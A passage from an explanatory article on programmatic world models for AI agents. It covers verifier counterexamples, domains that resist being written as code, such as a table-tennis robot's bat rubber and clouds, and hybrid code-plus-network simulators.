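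Proofs can close some of these gaps. A verifier checking that the ball always stays in the box would consider every allowed height and speed, including a fast ball just below the ceiling, and would return that case as a counterexample. Delgrange proposes a loop of this kind, in which the language model writes its program in a formal modelling language and uses the verifier's counterexamples to repair it. The agent then acts in the real environment and collects new experience, which is necessary because a proof can't reveal that the specification itself is wrong. Only a measurement would reveal a bounce of 0.8 instead of 0.75.

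### Domains that resist being written as code

The method works best where the state is a short list of named facts and people made the rules, as in games, accounting, stock control and scheduling. A language model can write a program for such a world in minutes, and an expert can read it. Schwoebel and colleagues limit their claims to these worlds and leave pixel-based ones to learned models.

Some physical systems are hard to simulate with hand-written programs because nobody knows the right equations at a useful scale. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained in a hand-built simulation, where the hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers approximated the rubber with three extra springs fitted to data. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but its error had no proven bound. Clouds are another example,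 since weather solvers have only approximate formulas for them.

Human behaviour and open-ended language are harder still. A program can store a customer's account balance exactly, but it has no comparable rule for what the customer will type next. In a street scene, code handles the positions of cars and the timing of traffic lights well, but not whether a child is about to run after a ball.

In such cases, developers can use code to keep the state and apply the known rules, and a network to predict only the part that nobody can write down, as NeuralGCM does for clouds. In a shop simulator, a program could handle orders, stock and refunds while a language model writes the customers' messages. An unrealistic message might still mislead an agent in training, but it couldn't create stock or change a balance except through calls that the program accepts.
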